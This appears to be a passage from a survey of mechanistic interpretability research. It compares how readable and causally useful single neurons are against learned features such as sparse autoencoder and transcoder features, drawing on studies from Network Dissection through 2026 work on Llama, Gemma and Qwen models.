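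The procedure is slow when people do every step. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which 21 participants each looked at two learned features of an image model, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. For each feature, they named the concept after seeing five of the images that activated it most strongly, then predicted whether its response to other images would be low, medium or high. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do both features. At that pace, one person would need more than 40 hours to judge 200 units, so most larger comparisons use language models as judges.

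Some methods don't use a description of the unit. A researcher can measure how similar a unit's top-activating images look, or how well its active areas match regions that people have already labeled in the images. In other tests, including some that compare neurons with transcoder features, the judge sorts examples.

### The dispute over random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single neurons deserve special attention. They compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. The networks included one for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The images seemed to share a meaning for both neurons and random directions, and the researchers concluded that there was "no distinction" between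 high-level neurons and random linear combinations of them. They judged this by eye, without a score.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, here a whole feature map, they marked the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then computed, for every concept,

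overlap = area that is both marked and labelled / area that is either marked or labelled

A unit counted as a detector of the concept it overlapped with most if that overlap was above 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing raters 15 image patches for each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and asking whether a phrase described most of the patches.

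| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human descriptions accepted on a second check | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The last two columns cover only the units that had a valid description, which more than a third of all units lacked. The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where the collection had too few terms for simple patterns. A unit that detects something outside the list of concepts gets a low score even if its meaning is clear.

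Bau and colleagues then multiplied the fifth layer's 256 activations by a random rotation matrix, so that each new axis was a random mixture of the old units, and counted detectors again. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotations did not affect what the network could do, because a later layer can reverse them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reported similar drops in AlexNets trained on two other image collections. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched the labels better than the best axis of a rotated layer.

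The two results are compatible because a few top images can share a theme even when the direction doesn't match any one concept. Suppose each of 256 units detects one kind of object, and each object appears independently in 1% of image patches. The lamp unit's top 0.5% of patches all show lamps and include half of all the lamps, so its overlap is 0.5. A random direction might instead give every unit a weight of +1/16 or −1/16. Its top 0.5% are mostly patches where about five objects with positive weights appear together. Even if lamps have a positive weight, only about 4% of these patches contain one, so the overlap is about 0.015, which is too low to count as a match.

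Cars, road signs and shop fronts often appear together in real photographs, so a patch that contains several of them is probably a street scene. A viewer who saw ten such patches would easily find a theme, even though no single label would match the direction across the whole collection. Szegedy and colleagues themselves noted that inspecting top images does not explain how a unit behaves on other inputs.

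The rotation experiment is good evidence that AlexNet's neurons are more readable than random directions, as one would expect if the activation function gives the layer a privileged basis. It does not show that neurons are the most readable directions available, because a random direction is almost always an arbitrary mixture and so a weak baseline. A better test compares neurons with directions chosen for a reason.

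### Directions chosen from the activations

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) chose directions using K-means clustering, which sorts activation vectors into K groups of similar vectors. The centre of each group gives a direction. They compared these directions with the 256 neurons of an early layer in ResNet50, an image classifier, which they trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object. They scored the readability of each direction by the average similarity between the five images that activated it most, as measured by a second image network.

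Klindt and colleagues first checked the similarity measure against an earlier experiment with people, which had cost $12,000. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. An automatic version of this test, using the similarity measure, predicted people's choices with a score of up to 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) in early layers. It did worse in later layers, so they mainly studied an early one.

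The K-means directions were more readable than the neurons, and the result was nearly the same with 128, 256 or 512 groups. They were also more readable than principal components and a small sparse autoencoder. In a further test, a program predicted which images would activate a unit, and its predictions were more accurate for K-means directions, even with images from the middle of the activation range. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smallest when it compared them by the kind of object they showed. This experiment therefore gives stronger evidence about simple visual properties than about abstract ones.

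The comparison favors K-means directions, because K-means groups images that the network represents similarly, and the score rewards top images that look alike. The human data also covered only single neurons, in a network trained on different images, so nobody had checked whether people would agree with the score for directions. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between K-means directions and neurons even in untrained networks with random weights, so part of the advantage must come from the images and the network's design rather than from learned features.

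They also tested the smallest possible combinations, by adding the activations of two neurons after putting them on a common scale:

gain = readability of (a + b) − the higher of the readabilities of a and b

Most pairs had a negative gain, but for a substantial minority the sum was more readable than either neuron, just as neurons 1 and 2 give the Texas feature only when added together. Neurons that were already readable had the least to gain. A researcher who studied only single neurons or only mixtures would therefore miss some readable features.

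The K-means directions were also more readable than single sites when the same analysis was applied to brain recordings, taken from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques viewing 1,379 images. Some of these directions were for faces, round objects and keyboard keys. The method's bias towards similar images applies here too.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. They wanted explanations to be complete as well as readable. The first of their two measures of completeness was the share of the activations' variance that a given number of units explains. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 principal components or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance.

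The second measure was ablation, in which Dey and colleagues removed units one after another, starting with those with the most variance, and recorded how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. In most layers, removing principal components did more damage than removing the same number of neurons. In a user study, people also found the most important components significantly more interpretable than the most important neurons. Dey and colleagues recommend against using neurons as the basic unit when explaining networks like AlexNet.

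Both completeness measures favour principal components almost by construction. No set of 42 directions can explain more variance than the first 42 components, so neurons could at best have tied on the first measure. On the second, removing one of the top components takes away far more of the signal than removing one neuron. Neurons could have won the user study, so it is the most informative of the three results. It also shows that Network Dissection's finding about random rotations does not extend to all rotations, because principal components are also a rotation, though one determined by the data. However, the study compared only the strongest components with the strongest neurons, and Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a feature that is hard to compute might not be among those components.

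### Random samples of neurons and learned features

Randomly chosen units give a fairer picture of a whole layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The smallest had about a million learned features.

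They first checked whether the autoencoder had just rediscovered neurons. For a random subset of features, they computed the correlation between each feature's activations and those of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it explained at most 9% of the variance in the feature's activation. The researchers also read the texts that activated some of the best matches and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the features and the neurons.

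One readability test compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to predict the unit's activations on text it had not seen. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. In a second test, Opus rated how well an explanation fitted the activating text, from 0 for completely irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and the features again scored higher. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and reported that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

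This is direct evidence that a typical learned feature is easier to read than a typical neuron in a large language model, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using a weighted sum. The autoencoder also keeps fewer than 300 of its million features active at a time, and features that are rarely active may be easier to describe. In Korznikov and colleagues' small language model, limiting the number of active neurons made single neurons much easier to describe, without combining any of them. The autoencoder's size also matters. In Templeton and colleagues' largest one, with 34 million features, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the million-feature one.

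Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a similar pilot comparison on DINOv3, an image model. For each unit, they steered an image generator to produce four pictures that activated the unit strongly but still looked natural, rather than using the photographs that activated it most. GPT-5.4 then named the concept that the four pictures shared and rated its clarity from 1 to 4.

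| Units | Number sampled | Average rating | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 2.24 | 28% |
| Learned features, from a transcoder | 100 | 2.90 | 74% |

With 100 units in each group, a gap of 46 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. But 28 of the neurons passed and 26 of the features failed, so knowing whether a unit is a neuron or a learned feature is a poor substitute for checking it.

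The gap between the ratings for neurons and features is more informative than the absolute ratings, because some raters were much more generous than others. In the main study, four people rated pictures that the same generator made for 100 learned features, and their average ratings were 2.31, 2.73, 2.90 and 3.57. The difference between the highest and lowest of these averages is almost twice the gap between neurons and features. A feature can also get a low rating because the generator can't draw what it represents. A version of the generator trained only on faces produced noticeably worse images for features of the same model.

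### Searching for readable neurons

The average readability of randomly chosen neurons can be low even if the layer contains a few very readable ones. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such exceptions in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one concept, such as a person's grandmother. The researchers gave the model records from an emergency department and used diagnostic codes as the concepts.

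They ranked all the neurons by how much information each one's activation gives about a diagnosis. From the ranks they computed two scores:

surprisal = −log(share of neurons that give at least as much information about the diagnosis)

selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / total surprisal for all diagnoses

Selectivity is close to 1 only if a neuron ranks near the top for one diagnosis and near the bottom for all the others. For each of four prediction tasks, the researchers picked the neuron and diagnosis with the best balance of the two scores.

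| Task | Diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital conditions | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results were statistically significant, and no neuron came close to responding to only one concept. The first row is less impressive than its p-value suggests, because a surprisal of 6.13 ranks the selected neuron fifth among the 2,304 searched (12 layers of 192). Four other neurons gave at least as much information about congenital conditions, so the selected neuron is not the only place where the model represents them. Selectivity also tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter.

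The "neurons" in this study are entries of the vector that each layer passes on, so they resemble coordinates of a residual stream more than units of an MLP layer. The modest results are therefore weak evidence about neurons in the ordinary sense.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, starts from a concept and measures how every MLP neuron responds to it. Wilam thinks researchers had good reasons to move from neurons to probes and autoencoders, because single neurons mix meanings, lists of "important" neurons have arbitrary cut-offs, and results from one study often failed to carry over to another. But Wilam adds that these methods train a second model on the first, which introduces a layer of interpretation that reading neurons directly avoids. Wilam argues only that a direct reading can be a proper measurement, with a stated unit and a known amount of noise, and takes no side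 on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit of analysis.

The demonstration uses OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, and elements of the Python language such as the "for" loop. For each one, the procedure is:

1. Generate hundreds of short programs that contain the element, and draw the surrounding code at the rates found in about 253,000 public Python files. Call this set A.
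2. Generate a matching set B, in which the same word appears in another role, for example "for" inside a comment.
3. Use a third set, of ordinary code, to measure each neuron's normal average μ and spread σ at similar positions.
4. Compute one number for each neuron: profile = average over A of (x − μ)/σ − average over B of (x − μ)/σ, where x is the neuron's activation.
5. Repeat with freshly drawn surroundings to see how much the numbers change.

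An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds more strongly to a real loop than to the bare word, by twice its normal spread. Repeating the measurement gave almost the same profile, with a median cosine of 0.986 over 188 elements. However, the repeats reuse the same basic code patterns, so Wilam warns that their agreement understates the uncertainty. Each use of the method includes nine checks. One check shuffles the labels of sets A and B and requires the true profile to be larger than nearly all the resulting profiles. The true profile passed, and was typically ten times as large as the shuffled ones.

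Wilam also tested whether the named neurons matter to the model by setting the 5% of neurons with the largest entries to zero for each of 16 elements whose grammar fixes the next word or symbol at some point. Compared with removing equally many random neurons, this raised the model's prediction error at those points by a median of 0.40 nats, which means the correct answer became about 1.5 times less likely. For Python's "try" statement, the increase was 5.95 nats, which made the correct answer almost 400 times less likely. The error rose more than it did for the average random set in 14 of the 16 cases.

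Although the method reads neurons directly, its results do not support single-neuron attribution. Five per cent of the neurons is 7,373 units, spread over all 24 layers. The profile has one number per neuron and, apart from the rescaling, is a difference of means, so it is a direction across all the layers. Many of the neurons are also in the sets for several elements. The sets for "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list, overlap by about 25%, five times the overlap expected by chance.

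The measurement also depends on which programs are in the test. Changing the mix of surrounding code typically changed a profile 2.3 times as much as redrawing the prompts did. Because the researcher has to name a concept first, the method cannot discover a feature that nobody has thought of. Wilam recommends it as a complement to sparse autoencoders, which can suggest concepts to test.

### What readability scores leave out

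A description based on top examples may fit only the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) criticises high activation cut-offs, such as Network Dissection's, for giving only a partial view of what a neuron recognises. In DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues found a learned feature for which the most strongly activating images all contained a tennis ball, while weaker ones showed green surfaces with painted lines and often no ball. The description "tennis ball" would fit the top examples but miss the tennis court. Templeton and colleagues likewise found that explanations fitted less well as activations weakened.

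The opposite error occurs when a unit fails to activate on inputs that match its description. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, because doing so requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. They confirmed that their Golden Gate Bridge feature activates on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

Readability scores also describe when a unit is active, not what its activity does. Templeton and colleagues studied another feature that responded to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. From these activations, the researchers concluded that it represents errors in code generally. To test its effect, they forced the feature to three times its maximum value while the model read correct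 code, and the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the corrected code would have given.

The feature's readability score would have been the same even if those interventions had changed nothing. A unit can also be important without being readable, like the counter in Smith's example. Oikarinen (2026) points out in *Beyond Top Activations* that explanations of a unit's effect on the output will need a different evaluation method from explanations of what activates it.

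Finally, an average over random units gives every unit the same weight. In the AlexNet layer that Dey and colleagues studied, 42 principal components contained 80% of the variance. A random sample of 100 components would include, on average, one of those 42, so the sample's average readability would mostly reflect components that each account for little of the variance. Weighting units by variance would bring back the preference for strong, easily computed features, and weighting them by their effect on the output requires ablations or other interventions.

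Scoring units one at a time can also favour a worse description of the network. In Smith's example, the network represents colour and shape separately, but a judge could still describe a learned feature for "red triangle" perfectly and give every such combination the highest score.

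## Tracing a model's behaviour through neurons and through learned features

Readability scores don't show how a unit's activity affects a model's output, so researchers also change units' activity and observe the output. Doing this for whole circuits gives a second way to compare neurons with learned features, since units are more useful if fewer of them are needed to explain a behaviour. By 2025 most detailed circuit studies used learned features, because researchers believed that neurons mixed too many meanings. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that neurons had not been tested fairly.

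### Measuring a circuit

Suppose a researcher claims that a small set of units, C, makes a model continue "The parents" with "are". They can measure the behaviour by m, the score the model gives to "are" minus the score it gives to "is". To test the claim, they fix units at their average activations and compute two ratios:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

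Here m(M) is the result for the full model, m(∅) is the result with every unit fixed, m(C) is the result with everything outside the circuit fixed, and m(not C) is the result with only the circuit fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

For example, let m be 4 in the full model and 0.5 with every unit fixed. If m is 3.65 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9. If m is 0.85 with only the circuit fixed, its completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, the three neurons that predicted "mirror" in Korznikov and colleagues' small model were faithful but far from complete.

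### Subject and verb in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues applied these measures to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. They took four tasks from an existing benchmark. Each example pairs a sentence with a version in which the subject is switched from singular to plural or the reverse.

| Original sentence and verb | Changed sentence and verb |
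|---|---|
| The parents … are | The parent … is |
| The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

They chose the circuits using 300 pairs per task and tested them on 40 others. Ablating almost 460,000 neurons one at a time, at every word, would take far too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect:

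score = (activation in the original − activation in the changed sentence) × slope

The slope is the rate at which m changes with the neuron's activation. A circuit of size k is the k units with the highest scores, and a neuron that scores high enough at two words counts as two units.

Most of the improvement came from using an MLP layer's activations instead of its output. Earlier circuit studies had compared learned features with the entries of the output, which has no privileged basis, so those comparisons provided little evidence about neurons. With activations, Arora and colleagues needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size.

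Sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits at this point. The remaining gap came from the way the researchers computed the slope. A standard method, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several points between the two activations (ten here), and the result can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, short for relevance patching, which works as follows:

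1. Run the model on the sentence and record its attention weights, the divisors in its rescaling steps and the factor that each neuron's nonlinear function applies.
2. Treat all of these as constants, which makes most of the model linear without changing its output on this sentence.
3. Compute the slope once in this simplified copy, halving it wherever the model multiplies two signals.
4. Test the resulting circuit in the original model.

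The halving prevents double counting in gated neurons. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, crediting each signal with its value times its slope gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, which is twice the true output.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, matching the circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder circuits had an advantage because they could also include the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, a remainder that neurons don't have. Neuron circuits also did well when the researchers chose them without using the changed sentences, and in two Gemma 2 models from Google.

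Agreement is a favourable test for neurons, though, because a model has to track whether a noun is plural in almost every sentence, and frequent features got dedicated neurons in the toy models of superposition. Two hundred units also do not amount to an explanation. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, as one would hope, but the automatic description of another high-scoring neuron is about the word "Times". The researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

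### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the same model. Researchers at Anthropic had studied it in 2025 with a cross-layer transcoder, whose learned features can write to several later layers at once. The neuron version had four steps:

1. Score each neuron by its contribution to the five most likely next tokens, and keep those that contribute at least 0.5% of the total.
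2. Leave out 12 neurons that are active in every task and at many positions. This left 257 neurons.
3. Look up each neuron in an existing catalogue of descriptions written by a language model.
4. Pick the neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions by hand, and group them.

The last step produced 23 neurons in six groups: six neurons for capitals, six for states, two for Dallas, two for Texas, four for saying a capital and three for saying Austin. The groups matched the categories from the Anthropic study, although the model and units were different.

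To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups (all except "state"), in ways that fitted their labels. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

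This is good causal evidence that Llama computes the state internally and that a few neurons carry the intermediate step, but much weaker evidence that a person can read the circuit. The researchers kept 9% of the traced neurons, chose them by their descriptions and already knew from the earlier study which categories to expect. The steering shows that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but not how much of the answer depends on the other 234. Räuker and colleagues warned about this kind of selection, which is just as easy with neurons as with directions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

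The labels also match the individual neurons only roughly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

Choosing neurons by description can also miss important ones. In an addition task, the researchers knew the right answer to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could search for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one good detector for each of the ten digits. The description of one nearly perfect detector for sums ending in 7 is about years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts on American presidents, so someone searching the catalogue for arithmetic would have missed it. The digit detectors are unlikely to be accidents, because the same search found no detectors for remainders after division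 by 3, 7 or 9, which ordinary addition does not use.

Some functions had no dedicated neuron. When the model gave the opposites of words in nine languages, hundreds of neurons carried information about the language, but none controlled it alone. The researchers also found no neuron that represented "opposite" for all the prompts.

### Neurons on a benchmark for autoencoders

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had already evaluated neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. They treated each neuron as a learned feature, with its output weights as the feature's direction. The table gives some of their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The fourth column shows the results when only the ten most active neurons at each token are kept.

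| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Classifying texts | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Removing a misleading clue | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Scattering of one concept (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

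Ignoring weak activations removes nearly all of the difference in the first row, but the scores in the first two rows are a poor guide to understanding, since an untrained model achieves most of the same score. The third row is a causal test in which researchers ablate the 20 units most closely linked to gender, to stop a classifier from guessing professions partly from gender. Learned features do clearly better on this test, though Ye and colleagues warn that the score is very unstable. Another causal test tries to change one fact about a place without changing its other attributes, and every method almost always failed to make the change.

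One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, and could interpret 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons limited to their top activations, 15 of the autoencoder features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features that respond to surface patterns, such as a particular word. For broader concepts the counts were 8, 9, 9 and 11, which are too close to tell apart with samples of this size.

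Most of the transcoder's features did not closely match any single neuron. Two thirds had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron's output direction, and only 3.2% had a similarity above 0.9 with any of them. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts that the model uses, or that it may have introduced features that the MLP layer doesn't contain. Their data did not show which explanation was correct.

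### Learned features that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders. They counted each gated neuron as two half-neurons, one for each sign of its activation. Each transcoder feature has an encoder, which reads from the layer's input, and a decoder, which writes to its output. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder had cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same half-neuron. Matches this close are practically impossible by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 entries, a random direction would typically have a similarity below 0.1 with even the closest of the 20,480 half-neurons.

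In most of the 13 public transcoders examined, the neuron features formed a distinct cluster. They were a minority of the learned features but were active more than ten times as often as the rest. The table shows some examples. Its first two columns of figures describe one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column gives averages over the second half of the model, with a threshold of 0.7.

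| Model | Share of learned features | Share of activity, one layer | Share of activity, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

So "about half of the activity in late layers" is a fair summary for many of the models, but not all. The table also shows how Ye and colleagues could find so few close matches when they counted every learned feature equally, including the many that are rarely active.

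A neuron feature is typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, and mostly when the neuron is strongly active. This selectivity makes the feature easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. Claude was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole activation range. Learned features may therefore be easier to interpret partly because they apply a threshold, which researchers can also apply directly to neurons.

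### Agreement with the layer's own computation

A transcoder can predict an MLP layer's output well while computing it differently. To compare the two computations, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian, a table that gives the change in every output entry for a small change in every input entry. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features of

(decoder of the feature) × (encoder of the feature)ᵀ

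They measured the agreement between this table A and the MLP layer's own table B as

agreement = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

which is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored only about 0.05. An equal number of the original neurons did at least as well as the transcoder in late layers.

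Neurons have an advantage in this test because the MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. But a feature that faithfully combined several neurons should also have agreed with the Jacobian. The low score for the remaining features is a serious problem for reading a transcoder as a description of how the layer works. However, the test covers only small changes to the input, so those features might still predict the effect of larger changes.

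In another experiment, the researchers replaced the MLP layers and examined the model's final predictions. Keeping only the most active neurons worked badly at first. After the researchers trained a linear correction for each layer, this method matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. Salfati's experiments on low-variance directions had also suggested that much of what improves reconstruction has little effect on predictions. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, while a standard transcoder learns only to match the layer's output.

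### Features that come back in a second run

If a learned feature is part of the model, two transcoders trained from different random starts should both find it. Sparse autoencoders often fail this test. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as stable if the other run had a close match for both its encoder and its decoder.

In transcoders with about 32,000 features each, 9,800 features were stable, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In transcoders with a million features, 22,000 were stable, including 10,500 neuron features. The number of stable features only slightly more than doubled when the transcoder was made about thirty times larger, and the larger number was close to the number of half-neurons in the layer. Many of the other features had barely changed from their random initial values during training.

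These transcoders keep a fixed number of active features at each token. The results differ for JumpReLU transcoders, which instead learn a separate threshold for each feature. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 stable features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features were not copies of neurons. Most of its active features had also moved far from their starting points. Shabalin and Piotrowski state in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer, but that claim is too strong given this result. They do not explain the extra stable features.

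Training can also hide a link between a transcoder's features and neurons. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Very different sets of directions can therefore achieve about the same transcoder training loss.

### Line breaks and addition

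Two earlier studies had explained a behaviour in detail, one with learned features and the other with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether explanations using the two kinds of unit agreed.

The first behaviour is deciding when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Gurnee and colleagues found learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are each most active at a certain distance from the start of the line. To look for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and plotted each unit's average activity against the position in the line. In layer 20, seven of the eight features with the cleanest peaks followed the activity curve of a single neuron, and most of those seven were also neuron features by weight.

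The cleanest examples were not typical. Of the 142 features across all layers that passed a looser test for having a peak, only 27 were neuron features. A single neuron can detect one stretch of the line, but a researcher needs several to describe position across the whole line, as with the days of the week. The average residual stream traces a smooth spiral as the position advances.

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. The neurons write to a shared 16-dimensional subspace of the output space, and their responses to numbers repeat at regular intervals, for example every 10 or every 50. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same subspace, 63 of which had decoders that closely matched one of the neurons.

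| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 that match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are probably artefacts of incomplete training. The last row makes that doubtful, because if the 24 did nothing, removing them along with the 63 should have left accuracy near 75%, not 31%. The 24 may hold a second copy of part of the signal, which matters only when the main copy is gone. The case supports the view that neuron features account for most of the behaviour, but it also shows that testing groups separately can underestimate the contribution of one of them.

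### Word pairs and the colour red

Neurons fail most clearly on specific combinations of words. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of the two words. Both kinds of unit separated the texts fairly well. They then found the text in a large general collection that activated each chosen unit most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for practically none of the neurons.

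The gap explains why classification scores can mislead. A neuron that responds to "security" and to many unrelated things may rank the test sentences correctly without representing the pair. On 113 broader tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming languages, the best single neuron slightly beat the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested, but those scores can mislead for the same reason.

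The transcoder's success with word pairs also depended on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, one type of transcoder found the right pair in 21.7% of cases and another in 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Neurons did unusually well in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, finding the right pair in 20.1% of cases. This is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its neurons are divided into many groups, called experts, and only a few experts are used for each token. Some of its neurons may have more specific roles because it has so many more of them.

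The other example asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". None of the three neurons that the researchers examined in layer 22 means just "red". One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder had a feature whose strongest examples all contained "red", and its output direction was roughly

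0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + smaller amounts of two other neurons

This mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. As with the Texas direction in the three-neuron example, the combination of ambiguous neurons is unambiguous. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, in this case generally by mixing two to four neurons. The evidence comes from a single prompt, and a different transcoder for the same model only copied the ambiguous neurons.

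### The case for learned features

Most of these results are compatible with the case for learned features. Word pairs and "red" are the sort of specific concept that a network with too few neurons would have to store in combinations of neurons, and researchers found them using learned features. In the random samples that Templeton and colleagues drew from Claude 3 Sonnet, typical learned features were also much easier to interpret than typical neurons. The successes with neurons mostly concern a few important neurons or neurons' strongest activations, so they are weaker evidence about an average neuron.

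Learned features can also give more compact explanations. When a circuit had only 10 to 100 active units per token, some of the public transcoders accounted for more of a prediction than neurons did, possibly because one feature can replace several neurons. In the early layers of all the transcoders tested, neuron features made up at most a third of the units in such circuits. A method that reads MLP neurons also does not help explain the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status.

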